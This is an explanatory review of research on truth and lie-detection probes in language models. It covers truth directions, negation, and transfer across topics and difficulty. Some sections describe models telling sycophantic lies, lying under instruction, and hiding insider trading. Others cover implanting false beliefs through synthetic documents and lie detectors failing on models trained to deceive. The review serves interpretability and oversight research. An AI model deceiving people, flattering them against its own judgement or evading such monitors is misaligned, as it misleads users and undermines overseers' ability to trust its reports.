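The team also saw the two phases in small transformers with MLPs trained on English sentences about topics such as where people work, again with 1% of the texts false. By the end of training, true and false texts were almost perfectly separable in the last layer. But each model learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment can't show whether a single signal would cover several kinds.

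### Tests in Llama and Pythia

The hypothesis predicts that a language model trained on ordinary text will rely less on its stored facts after false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B with sentences about which languages people speak. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones.

Linear probes separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. To test whether this difference affects the answer, the team steered layer 11 towards "true", using the difference between the average vectors for true and false sentences at a strength of 3. This tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences, partly reversing the effect of the misleading context.

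These results fit the hypothesis but don't rule out other explanations. A model would also become less likely to give the correct answer if it inferred an unreliable author, as the persona hypothesis proposes, or if it treated the prompt as a game in which every answer has to be wrong.

The training history of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released many intermediate versions, gives mixed support. The table shows how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a probe classified the statements before it as true or false.

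| Training steps | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Memorisation rises faster at first, but the truth signal starts to emerge long before memorisation is complete. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout a large model's training. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the signal in Pythia, where the signal builds up gradually over many layers. The toy model's circuit is therefore one way a truth signal can arise, but probably not the way it arises in large models.

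### True or merely frequent

The main limit of Ravfogel and colleagues' toy model is that it defines the true attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in training. If 99% of the texts had paired France with Lyon, the same circuit would have marked "France Lyon" as true and "France Paris" as false. The signal shows whether a statement agrees with what the model has memorised, so it indicates truth only where the training text is mostly right.

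The errors in the toy world are also unusually easy to detect because they are random, unlike popular misconceptions, which many people share. To test how much this matters, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors his program could have generated. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

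When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of comparisons. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, it did so in 48.8%, slightly under half because the false solutions were slightly shorter. When the false rule was also more common than the correct one, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

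Similarly, the models showed no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which Krestnikov had consistently replaced each name with another, for example "France" with "Japan". In one exception among his mathematical tests, the correct solution received 55.6% against a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each problem. Krestnikov has no explanation for this result, and all his models are tiny by current standards. Still, his findings suggest that training on text favours truth mainly because mistakes tend to differ from one another, and that this advantage disappears when everyone makes the same mistake.

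Repeating a falsehood often enough in training can also make a model give it as an answer. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on repeated false content. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8–100% of the time. But in a card game that depended on the same facts, they made false choices only 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true content. A false answer to a direct question therefore doesn't show that the falsehood affects everything else the model does.

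The two hypotheses make different predictions about popular myths, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A signal that compares statements with the most frequent version would mark the myth as true wherever it appears more often than its corrections. A signal based on personas could mark it as false if the sources that reject it are the ones that agree with one another on most other subjects. This second signal would go wrong where those sources share an error, or where the model recognises them only by their formal style.

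## Whether one signal covers all kinds of true statement

If the persona hypothesis is right, a single signal for truth should cover many topics. Circuits that compare statements with memorised facts might instead develop separately for each kind of fact. Researchers can test whether one signal covers many topics (the uniformity condition) by fitting a probe on some kinds of statement and applying it to others.

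### The first truth probes

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected models to represent truth because this helps them predict what comes next. They collected 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, and trained a small neural network to classify them from a language model's vectors. They always trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

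On average, the network classified 71% of the statements correctly from the vectors of OPT-6.7B and 83% from those of Llama 2 7B. With vectors from OPT's best layer, the network's accuracy ranged from 61% on statements about animals to 81% on statements about cities. The same kind of network reached only 54% on vectors from BERT, an older language model, so the higher accuracies probably didn't come from the words alone.

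This method needs statements that people have already labelled as true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels by using a logical property of truth. They took yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and wrote out each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one text in each pair is true. They subtracted the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply detect the answer word. They then looked for a probe whose probabilities of truth for the two texts, p⁺ and p⁻, minimise

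loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is there because a probe could make the first zero by giving every statement a probability of 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

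Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe fitted with labels. For GPT-J, the only decoder-only model among them, the figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. In another model, UnifiedQA, a prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%.

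However, nothing in the loss refers to truth, so a probe that detected which answer most people would give could minimise it just as well. The loss also doesn't determine which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements, so Burns and colleagues tried both labellings in their evaluation and reported the one with the higher accuracy.

### Why "not" reversed the probes

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method using a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

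| Layer (of 60) | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after training on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

An accuracy of 37% is more informative than 50%, because it means the classifier tended to give the wrong answer, as if "not" weren't there. The results in the last column were still poor, even though the training data included the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

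Marks and Tegmark then found that linear probes fitted on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic do carry over to other topics. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for both results. They approximated the vector of each statement as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average vector for statements of that topic and form. The number τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only when the statement is affirmative, and its sign flips when the statement contains "not".

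| Statement | τ | p | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lima is in Peru" | 1 | 1 | t_G + t_P |
| "Lima is in Kenya" | −1 | 1 | −t_G − t_P |
| "Lima is not in Kenya" | 1 | −1 | t_G − t_P |
| "Lima is not in Peru" | −1 | −1 | −t_G + t_P |

Suppose a probe uses the difference between the average true and average false vectors. On affirmative statements alone, it will find the direction t_G + t_P. Its score for a true negated statement, relative to the average, is then

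(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe works on negated statements if t_G is longer than t_P, fails completely if they are equally long, and gives reversed answers if t_P is longer. Fitting it on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

In layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both forms with an AUROC of 0.98. Bürger and colleagues had fitted it only on simple English sentences, but it also worked on sentences with "and" or "or" and on German translations. They found a similar pair of directions in other models, including versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2.

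They also had Llama 3 play roles such as an estate agent who wants to hide a termite problem. A classifier based on t_G distinguished 49 clear lies from 55 clearly honest replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe. This is good evidence of generality, but the sample was small and one of the researchers labelled it.

Even after Bürger and colleagues removed both directions from the vectors, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. This leftover signal did not work on other topics. They also stress that two dimensions is only a minimum for truth, and that other kinds of statement might reveal more.

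### Layers and harder tasks

Bürger and colleagues chose a single layer for each model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi fitted probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, on nine tasks of increasing difficulty (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation among a task's vectors lies along its truth direction in layer 25.

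| Task | Example | Where truth becomes readable | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." | Early to middle layers | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." | Early to middle layers | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Two such sentences joined by "and" | Early to middle layers | 29.3% |
| Count over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." | Early to middle layers | 3.3% |
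| Count over five cities | The same with five names | Late layers | 1.1% |
| Double count over six cities | "Exactly 2 … in Germany and 1 in Greece" | Late layers | 1.1% |
| One operation | "37 + 15 = 52." | Late layers | 1.0% |
| Two operations | "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48." | Late layers | 0.7% |
| Three operations | "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13." | Late layers | 0.5% |

Probes fitted on single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, though, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false sentence above nearly every true one. In the middle layers, they began to work on negated facts too.

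The lengths of t_G and t_P can explain this change. In layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%, so the formula above predicts reversed answers. In layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, which was shrinking. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. The early layers may mainly represent whether "Paris" and "France" go together, and only later layers may take account of "not".

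This doesn't fully explain the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann took their vectors from the last nine layers of a 60-layer model, where transfer should have been good judging by the Llama 3.1 results. They used an older model and a more complex classifier, and either could explain the difference.

In layer 25, the probe for single facts still worked on negated and joined facts, but not on counts over five or six cities. With only two cities, the model can check "Exactly 2" by looking up both, without counting. A probe fitted on two-city counts had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counts, while one fitted on five-city counts reached 0.82. The difficulty seems to start when the model has to count. For probes fitted and tested on the same task, the AUROC fell from about 1 with two cities to about 0.8 with three, and changed little with longer lists.

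Arithmetic probes also lost accuracy with each added operation, and a probe for two operations scored below 0.65 on statements with three. But the model may not have computed whether (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) is 13 by the time it reaches the full stop, in which case a probe could not find any information about the statement's truth. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, so the arithmetic results are weak evidence against a common signal. The counting result is stronger evidence, because the five-city vectors evidently contained some information about truth that the two-city probe missed.

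Transfer in the other direction was surprisingly good. The probe for one arithmetic operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks. Statements about sums share few words with statements about cities, so at this level of difficulty the model seems to represent truth in partly the same way for both.

The researchers also tested the effect of instructions by putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, the truth directions found with the instruction were almost at right angles to those found without it. With the instruction, probes for one and two arithmetic operations reached 1.0 and 0.96 on simple facts, but transfer to the harder factual tasks stayed poor. In the Gemma models, mainly the counting probes improved.

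Putting random words before the statement and "Answer:" after it changed the direction less and did not improve transfer. When the team kept the question but left out "Answer:", the direction was close to the original one. One possible reason is that the vector at "Answer:" may partly represent the "yes" or "no" the model is about to output, which a probe fitted at the end of a plain sentence can't rely on. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that a change of wording can weaken the separation even without new instructions.

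### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Poulis and colleagues varied the difficulty of the statements. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, varied what makes them true. Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B, and they used five kinds of truth:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
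- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- Ethical: judgements of whether an action such as "I told the jury the correct information" is wrong

Probes fitted on any one of these kinds of truth worked well on the others. A probe fitted on definitional truth, for instance, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. Most probes also worked on some existing deception tests, such as one in which a model hides insider trading.

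The probes worked badly on two new datasets. To collect sycophantic lies, the team asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again after a message from a supposed expert who preferred a certain answer. The model switched to the expert's answer in 8.5% of cases, and the team counted these switches as lies. In the honest comparison cases, the expert preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both kinds of case, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

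The researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this prompt with true and false statements. They counted the true statements as lies because these broke the instruction, and called this expectation-inverted lying.

| Dataset | Counts as honest | Counts as lying |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of truth | A true claim | A false claim |
| Sycophantic lying | Agreeing with the expert and with its own earlier answer | Agreeing with the expert against its own earlier answer |
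| Expectation-inverted lying | A false claim, as instructed | A true claim, against the instruction |

On both of these datasets, probes fitted on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55. But when Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the datasets together, it did about as well on each as the best probe for that dataset alone. They infer that a general direction exists even though probes fitted on single datasets don't find it. Their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis is that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from those that work in every domain to those that work in only one.

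On the expectation-inverted dataset, a probe that detected plain truth, whatever the prompt, would have an AUROC near 0, because the true statements are labelled as lies. The score of 0.55 suggests that the instruction to be dishonest changed the vectors so much that true and false statements no longer separated along the old direction. Some of the plain signal seems to remain, since a probe fitted on the expectation-inverted data scored 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it ranked true and false statements partly in reverse.

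For the same reason, the direction that works on all the datasets can't be a direction for plain truth. It has to put true claims on the "honest" side in most datasets and on the "lying" side in one. It might track whether the model gives users what they asked for, which would be a fact in one case and a falsehood in another. Or it might combine several unrelated signals.

### Comparing directions

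Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Most of the truth directions in Ying and colleagues' study had cosine similarities near 0 with one another, even where probes transferred almost perfectly.

The explanation is that ordinary cosine similarity gives equal weight to every dimension. The vectors have 8,192 dimensions, but nearly all the variation lies in fewer than 100. Two probes can differ widely in the other dimensions without giving different answers. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test vectors, which records how much the dimensions vary and how far they vary together:

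similarity(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

For example, two probes with directions a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary similarity is 0. If the test vectors have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, the weighted similarity is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8. The weighted similarity is high because the probes differ only in the second dimension, which rarely changes a score by much.

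The weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. The weighted similarity is the correlation between two probes' scores on the test statements, which helps explain the close fit. If one probe is nearly perfect on that dataset, another that gives similar scores must also do well.

The result shows that a right angle between two truth directions is poor evidence that a model represents two kinds of truth separately. Ying and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work that found nearly orthogonal truth directions for different tasks. It also applies to the angles Poulis and colleagues measured with and without instructions, so their transfer tests are better evidence than the angles.

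### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues ran the same tests on base models and found that sycophantic lies were closer to other falsehoods in these than in chat models. Probes fitted on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

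They suggest that chat models may be more sycophantic than base models partly because post-training moved the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of other falsehoods. The comparison shows that the two changes occur together, but not that one causes the other. Even in base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection, so a sycophancy detector needs examples of sycophancy for both kinds of model.

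### Steering with general and specific directions

If the general direction were the model's own marker for truth, pushing the vectors along it should make correct answers more likely. Ying and colleagues tested this in Llama 8B with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how pushing the vectors changed the difference between the two answers' log probabilities.

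Steering with domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, equivalent to multiplying the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 1.05 and 0.93. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer. Where it favoured the wrong answer, steering did almost nothing, so the domain-specific directions did not correct its mistakes.

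The test favoured the specific directions somewhat, because most of them came from factual statements and the questions were factual too. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. If so, the general direction could still be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it.

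### What success and failure of transfer can show

A probe can fail to transfer between topics even when the model has a general truth signal. Suppose one number in a model's vectors is 1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. Another number is 3 for true statements about cities and −3 for false ones, but for statements about sums it is spread evenly between −3 and 3, regardless of truth. A probe that uses the difference between the average vectors of true and false city statements gives the city number three times as much weight as the general one. On sums, the city number adds so much noise that the probe's AUROC is only about 0.6. A probe fitted on both topics can learn to give the city number no weight.

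But a probe that succeeds on every topic it was fitted on may be combining separate signals for different topics. Suppose the model has no general truth signal, only one number that marks truth for statements about cities and is 0 for all others, and another that does the same for sums. A probe that adds the two numbers would be perfect on both topics, even though the topics share no signal.

| AUROC of the probe | With a general signal | With a patchwork |
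|---|---|---|
| Fitted on cities, tested on sums | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Fitted on both, tested on both | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted on both, tested on medical claims | 1 | 0.5 |

The two differ clearly only in the last row, so tests on new kinds of statement matter more than joint fitting. Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024), cited by Ying and colleagues, found that probes fitted on more than 40 varied datasets transferred well to new tasks, while probes fitted on one dataset lost about 25% in accuracy. This suggests that the signal is somewhat general, as do the estate agent's lies and the transfer from sums to cities.

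Other evidence suggests something between the two extremes. When Ying and colleagues removed one general direction from the vectors and fitted another probe, they found a new direction at right angles to the first that also worked across the datasets. They could repeat this several times, so there is no single general direction. When they erased the information about one kind of truth at a time, probes for the other kinds were still perfect on their own data but stopped working on some of the other datasets. In a mathematical model of these results, most of the shared information was in directions common to three to six domains. Ying and colleagues call this a patchwork of partially overlapping directions.

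They therefore warn that even a probe fitted on very varied data may miss a new form of deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports such a failure. When a prompt told the model to lie, four lie detectors, two of them probes on internal vectors, did better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. A detector that read the models' written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82, but it had an advantage because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify what these models believed.

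## What the signal tracks: truth, familiarity, context or belief

A probe that works on many topics may still be detecting something other than truth. In most test sets, the true statements also sound more familiar, appear in more texts and match what the model treats as true. To find out which of these properties a probe detects, researchers need statements that have some of them but not others.

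| What the probe might detect | A case where it differs from truth |
|---|---|
| Familiar wording | "In Peru, Lima is" is true but oddly put |
| What most texts say | "Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is a common claim but, as far as doctors can tell, false |
| What the prompt has established | "The children are wet", after a wrong description of a picture as showing children in water |
| What a character would hold | "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", for a model playing Charles Darwin |
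| What the model itself treats as so | "Cakes bake best at 450°F", for a model that researchers have trained to accept this |

### Familiar wording

If a model represents truth regardless of wording, true and false sentences should be equally easy to separate however they are worded. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* tests this with over 2,000 probes on ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed the word order to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, translated them into French and Spanish, and negated them. They fitted a new probe on each altered set, so a low score would suggest that the model's vectors separated true from false less well, not that the probe had seen only ordinary sentences.

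They measured how unfamiliar each set was by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss per token. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step. For OLMo 7B, whose training text is public, perplexity tended to be lower when the statements contained phrases common in that text.

In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes, non-linear probes and P(True) (the model's own probability that a statement is true) all separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. For all three methods, the AUROC fell as perplexity rose. For the trained probes, it fell faster in the 70B version of the model than in the 8B.

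The model separates true from false less well when the wording is unfamiliar, but this doesn't mean that the probes detect odd wording instead of truth. In each altered set, the true and false statements are equally odd, so a probe that detected only oddness would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The test can't exclude other kinds of familiarity, such as how often "Lima" and "Peru" occur together, because that association survives a change of word order.

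Altered sentences may simply be harder to read. Five typos in a sentence as short as "Lima is in Peru" can make both names unrecognisable, and a person who can't decipher the result may still know where Lima is. To partly address this, the researchers selected the exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their standard form. Probes did better on these questions to begin with, but their AUROC fell about as steeply as on the full set.

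So the decline isn't limited to facts the model hasn't learned. But the model had answered only the original questions, and it may not have been able to process the altered ones. P(True), which depends on the model's response to the altered statement, also got worse, as we would expect in that case. A better test would give the model the altered questions and look for cases where it answers correctly but the probe fails.

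Translation and negation don't fit the general pattern. Translation lowered the AUROC sharply but hardly raised perplexity, possibly because French and Spanish words break into more tokens. The later tokens of a word are easy to guess, so perplexity may understate how unfamiliar the sentence is. Negation didn't change perplexity or lower the AUROC of newly fitted probes, so the vectors of negated statements contained the information that probes fitted on other statements had missed.

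The two Gemma 3 models also seem to be exceptions, because their AUROC hardly fell, but a probe that barely beats chance on unaltered statements has little room to get worse. The researchers excluded the smallest Llama model from their comparison of sizes for this reason, since its AUROC was only 0.59 on those statements. For the smaller Gemma model, the slope of the linear probes' decline was 0.00 on all four sets of statements, with a standard error of 0.00, as it would be if those probes had performed at chance from the start.

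### What most texts say

A model learns about the world from text, so researchers can train it on texts that contradict the facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treat a false claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They repeated this for 24 claims, one at a time. Some were plausible reports about recent events, and others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

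The team then fitted probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to pairs. Each pair contained a correct statement, such as that cakes bake at 350°F, and the implanted false one, such as that they bake at 450°F. An implant counted as successful only if the probe marked the false statement as true and the correct one as false. This usually happened, except with the most absurd claims.

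Cakes bake at 350°F, so a probe that marks 450°F as true detects, at best, what the model has come to treat as true rather than truth itself, as in the toy model with one hidden bit. We can still call the signal a belief, since a person who had read only doctored cookbooks would have the same false belief.

The results for the implanted claims don't show whether the probe detects what the model treats as true or what most of its training text states, because the new documents changed both. The inverse cube law doesn't separate these explanations either. The probes tended to reject claims of this sort, even though 40,000 documents asserted this one, but the original training text surely contains many more statements of the correct law, so most of the text was still right. A better test would be a popular misconception, like those in TruthfulQA, that a model rejects even though most of its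 training text repeats it.

In a stricter test, the team looked for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They then repeatedly fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed the most plausible ones, which were all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about somewhat earlier events.

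Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieves the claims the probes flagged. They examined one of these probes and found that it relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have responded to their style.

### What the prompt has established

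Most tests of truth probes use single sentences, but in a conversation the truth of one statement often depends on an earlier one. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) studies how earlier sentences change a probe's output in Llama 2 and OLMo. In one dataset, the prompt describes a picture the model can't see (e.g. "Four children are playing in some water") and then makes a claim (e.g. "The children are wet"). The other dataset pairs school science questions with facts that support the right answer and contradict a wrong one.

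The prompt labels the description or the facts as either correct or incorrect. The table shows the average probability of truth from a probe on Llama 2 7B that the team fitted without any such context.

| Later statement | Context called correct | Context called incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Science answer that the facts support | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Science answer that the facts contradict | 0.24 | 0.41 |
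| Picture claim that the description supports | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Picture claim that the description contradicts | 0.31 | 0.28 |

With the science questions, the probe's output changed in the right direction. Calling the facts incorrect brought the two averages closer together, and some difference should remain because the model may have known the answers anyway. With the pictures, accepting or rejecting the description in the prompt made almost no difference. This may be because the wording of a claim in this dataset often gives away whether the description supports it, which Schouten and colleagues think affected the probe.

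Irrelevant text also changed the output. The team divided the change caused by an unrelated sentence by the change caused by the relevant one. For example, if the relevant facts raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.78 and an unrelated sentence lowers it from 0.50 to 0.25, the ratio is 0.25/0.28, or about 0.9. For the same probe on the science questions, the average ratio was 0.90 for unrelated sentences and 1.04 for strings of random characters. Probes fitted on prompts with context did better, with ratios of 0.58 and 0.52. A change in a probe's score after a new message is therefore weak evidence that the model's assessment has changed, unless we also know how much meaningless text would have moved the score.

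The team also pushed the vectors of the supporting facts towards "false" in Llama 2 13B. The probability that the probe assigned to the supported answer fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability it assigned to contradicted answers rose. Because they did not measure the effect on the model's output, this shows only that one statement's position along the direction influences the position of the next.

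A prompt can even reverse how a probe classifies a claim. Slocum and colleagues tried 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation) for each of their false claims and kept the most convincing one. The probes then classified most of the false claims as true and the correct ones as false, much as they did after training on documents. But when a second model argued against the claim for four turns, the prompted model often gave it up, while the models trained on documents usually defended it. Models with similar probe results can therefore differ in how firmly they hold a claim.

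Training can also make a model believe what its prompt states. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training on several hundred synthetic documents per fact, with the fact shown in the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs gave way to push-back more easily than beliefs acquired from documents alone.

### What a character would hold

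A model playing Darwin will write that light travels through an aether, a substance once thought to fill space. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing such a role also changes the signal for truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical people and five typical figures from past eras. For each character, they collected claims now known to be false that the character would have accepted, and other false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

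With only a prompt, the model answered every question about its name, era and occupation in character, but its probe scores changed little. The researchers then compared three kinds of further training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, called Open Character Training, trained the model on an account of the character's outlook and on descriptions of itself as that character. The third, included for comparison, used bad medical advice. Such narrow training can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

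The table gives the results for false claims that fit the character or the misaligned model. The probe's scores are scaled so that ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. To test how firmly the model held a claim, the researchers had it state the claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim in a new task |
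|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its probe score is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, while its percentages cover 13 kinds of statement. The probe and the behaviour agree within the first two rows. A model can learn to speak like a character without treating the character's errors as true. Deeper training changes both how the model speaks and, to some extent, the signal.

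The shallow role had some effect. After training on 300 answers, the model stood by 14% of the errors that its character would have shared, but only 0.5% of other errors on the same topics. It stood by 65% of the claims that are true today and the character would also have accepted. It often stayed in character when it withdrew an error, so it hadn't simply dropped the role under pressure.

The scores also suggest that the probe detects more than belief. The historical errors averaged 0.43 after training on 300 answers. Training had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 without any role, whereas ordinary false statements average 0 on this scale. The model presumably doesn't believe in the aether that strongly, so the probe may be responding to how plausible the errors sound or how many old texts assert them. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may detect coherence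 or likelihood instead of belief. They also found only a weak correlation (0.21) between a statement's score and whether the model would stand by it.

A prompt to play Darwin hardly changed the probes' outputs, whereas the persuasive prompts of Slocum and colleagues reversed them. The most likely explanation is that the persuasive prompts argued for a specific claim. The Darwin prompt describes his identity, era and style and the limits of his knowledge, so the model has to work out what he would say about light. Other roles can disturb the signal much more. When researchers told a model to play a dishonest person, as in the experiment on expectation-inverted lying, probes for plain truth did barely better than chance.

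### What the model itself treats as so

So far, we have assumed that a model has beliefs for a probe to detect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this assumption using only models' behaviour. If a model has a belief about something, a single number representing its degree of belief should predict its answers to many different questions on that subject.

One of their three domains was medicine. The model received a patient's data and had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the others, it had to identify the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, where players have secret roles, and predict the results of social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per domain, the researchers used 16 prompts. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet. From some of the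 answers, they estimated the model's degree of belief z and used it to predict the others. For decisions with a stated threshold τ, they assumed that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + β [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(τ / (1 − τ))]

Here p is the probability that the model acts, α is its general tendency to act, and β measures how sharply its decisions change near the threshold. Suppose the instructions say that missing a sick patient is twice as bad as testing a healthy one, which makes the threshold 1/3. With α = 0 and β = 4, the model would order the test with a probability of about 0.99 if its degree of belief were 0.6, and about 0.17 if it were 0.25.

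For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers of weaker models were much harder to predict. With capable models, the formula also worked on domains and types of decision that the researchers hadn't used to fit it, and a version with two numbers per case did no better than a version with one.

This is good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps to predict what they do, at least for questions with two possible answers. But it doesn't show that a belief is stored in the model's vectors, because the model could recompute the same estimate from the patient's data each time. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's degree of belief changes while it reasons about a case. A probe applied before the reasoning starts may therefore detect something other than the belief that guides the answer.

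A model's statements about belief are even weaker evidence. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may well be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something implies that you believe it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether 200 sentences of this form made sense. Overall, the models accepted them less often than coherent sentences and more often than contradictions such as "It is raining, but it isn't", as people do.

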